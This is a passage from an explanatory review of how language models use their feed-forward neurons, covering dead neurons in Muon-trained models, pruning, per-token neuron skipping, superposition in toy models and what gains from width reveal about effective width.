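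By contrast, Luo, Song and colleagues found that model size had little effect on the share of active neurons. As size increased from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the share expected with unlimited data rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. Their models had similar proportions, whereas released models also differ in shape and training, so the trend in Gemma may not be due to size alone. The two papers also cover mostly different sizes and use different measures of quality.

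### Dead neurons in models trained with Muon

None of these percentages measures how many neurons are not used on any token. Dewulf and colleagues looked for such neurons in two open-weight models trained with Muon. They froze each model's weights and averaged its gradients over more text. They counted a neuron as dead if Muon's squared updates to its gate weights and to its input weights would each be less than 1% of the average neuron's, and if its typical output was below 5% of the layer's median.

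In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters and GELU-based gates, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead. They were concentrated in the early layers, and fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each layer beyond the tenth were dead. Almost all the dead neurons were dead on each of four data sets covering web text, code and mathematics, so they are unlikely to be specialized for one of these subjects.

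Laguna-XS.2 had a much higher share of dead neurons in its first layer, about 2,340 of 8,192 (28.6%). Its later layers consist of many small feed-forward networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the experts.

They trace these deaths to the way Muon divides its updates among neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and two inputs. The update is then a table with four rows and two columns, and Muon makes the columns perpendicular and equally long. The columns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) meet this condition but leave the third and fourth neurons unchanged. Muon produces roughly this update if those two neurons have had very small gradients, so they fall further behind. In a layer with no more neurons than inputs, as in Laguna's small experts, Muon has to give every neuron an equally large update.

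In their own training runs, Dewulf and colleagues eliminated dead neurons by rescaling the updates to the same size for every neuron in the wide layers. In a 340-million-parameter model, this also lowered the loss on held-out text. But keeping neurons alive didn't guarantee a better model. At 1.1 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 55.5 with this correction, 56.0 with ordinary Muon and 57.2 with Aurora, a more elaborate correction.

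Dewulf and colleagues describe their counts in released models as preliminary, because they had only the final weights, not the original training data. They also didn't include any models trained with AdamW, and they didn't merge duplicates. A good measurement of effective width would have to count all three kinds of lost neuron in the same model, on a very large sample, before and after training. None of the measurements described here does this for a current gated model.

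### Removing neurons permanently

Structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, tests how many a model can do without. Pruning a gated neuron means removing its gate, input and outgoing weights together. The result depends heavily on how researchers choose the neurons. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) found that three of the selection rules it tested on Llama 3.2 immediately ruined the model's quality.

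Further training can hide these differences. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) pruned Llama-3.2-1B and then retrained it. Removing random components worked about as well as removing those with the lowest importance scores. If the model had contained a large, easily identified group of useless neurons, removing those should have worked clearly better. Retraining also lets the remaining neurons take over new work, so recovery doesn't show that the removed neurons were unused. The percentage of neurons that a language model can spare therefore depends on the selection rule, the retraining and the tasks.

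Skipping different neurons for each token works better than removing the same ones for all tokens. On Llama 3 models, *WIDE* (2026) chose which groups of neurons and attention heads to use for each token, and outperformed the best fixed-width method it tested by up to 18.7%. Luo, Song and colleagues also report that skipping neurons token by token does much less harm than pruning them permanently. Both results suggest that many neurons that are useless on one token are necessary on another.

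### More features than neurons

There is also a pressure to use every neuron more than once. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a particular word or topic. If there are more useful features than neurons, the network can let several features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a small network that squeezes n features through m hidden neurons and then tries to restore them:

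h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features' values and y is the reconstruction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that up to m features can have directions at right angles to each other, but with more than m features, some directions must overlap.

With two features and one neuron, the weights W = (1, −1) and b = 0 give h = x₁ − x₂. The reconstruction is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. The inputs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5) give h = 0.8 and h = −0.5, and the model reconstructs both inputs correctly. If both features are present, as in (0.8, 0.5), the result is (0.3, 0), so each value is 0.5 too low.

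How well two features can share a neuron depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has a random value between 0 and 1 when present. Sharing the neuron gives an average squared error of p²/3. If the neuron represents only the first feature and the network always outputs the second feature's average, the error is p/3 − p²/4. For p = 0.05, these errors are about 0.0008 and 0.016, so sharing makes the error about 19 times smaller. Above p = 4/7, representing only one feature gives the smaller error.

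Text contains many features that are each rare, and superposition helps most with rare features. A spare neuron would then be useful for separating features that interfere with each other. This fits Ribot and colleagues' theorem that an extra neuron can always improve an imperfect fit. But a dead ReLU neuron gets no gradient, so a layer can have dead neurons even while its other neurons represent too many features. Dead neurons in OPT therefore don't prove that its early layers had more neurons than they could use.

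When neurons are scarce, training may discard features rather than neurons. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models with 1,000 features and found that most features' weight vectors ended up with a length near 1 or 0. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and changing the weight decay changed how many features the network kept.

It is less certain how closely language models resemble these toy models, whose hidden neurons have no activation function. Elhage and colleagues point out that real networks contain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as expected under superposition. They expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure that the toy models' detailed geometry and training behaviour will.

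### What gains from width show

Larger language models generally reach lower loss, which is partly why developers have kept widening them. If training always reduced a network to the same small size, extra neurons would bring no lasting benefit. The gains from width are therefore evidence against the strongest version of sparsity bias, but they don't show that a wide model uses all its neurons.

Suppose widening a layer from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons raises its effective width from 900 to 1,500. The loss can fall even though the share of unused neurons rises from 10% to 25%. The larger OPT models, for example, are more capable than the smaller ones but have more dead neurons.

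The lower loss also shows only that training didn't find an equally good function in the narrower network. A layer of 1,000 neurons might still be able to compute the wider network's function. Besides letting a network compute a better function, width may help training find one, as it did in Şimşek and colleagues' imitation experiment. Larger language models also usually have more layers and more training data, so the gain from width alone is hard to isolate.

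In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) studied how feed-forward layers use extra width in GPT-2, Llama-style models and a related design called nGPT. They used two counts of the directions in which a layer's activity varies. The "hard rank" counts mainly the strongest directions, while the "soft rank" gives more weight to weak ones. For example, if one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1, the hard rank is about 3.6 and the soft rank about 6.3.

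As width increased, the soft rank grew steadily along a power law, but the hard rank grew less predictably and more slowly than the width. The extra neurons therefore mostly added weak directions. These directions may still matter for rare features, and a low rank alone doesn't show that neurons are unused.

Dewulf and colleagues varied only the width of the feed-forward layers in their 340-million-parameter design. Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as the layers became wider, which suggests that the models trained with Muon used the added neurons less effectively. How much of a wide layer is wasted seems to depend on both the optimizer and the number of neurons the task needs.
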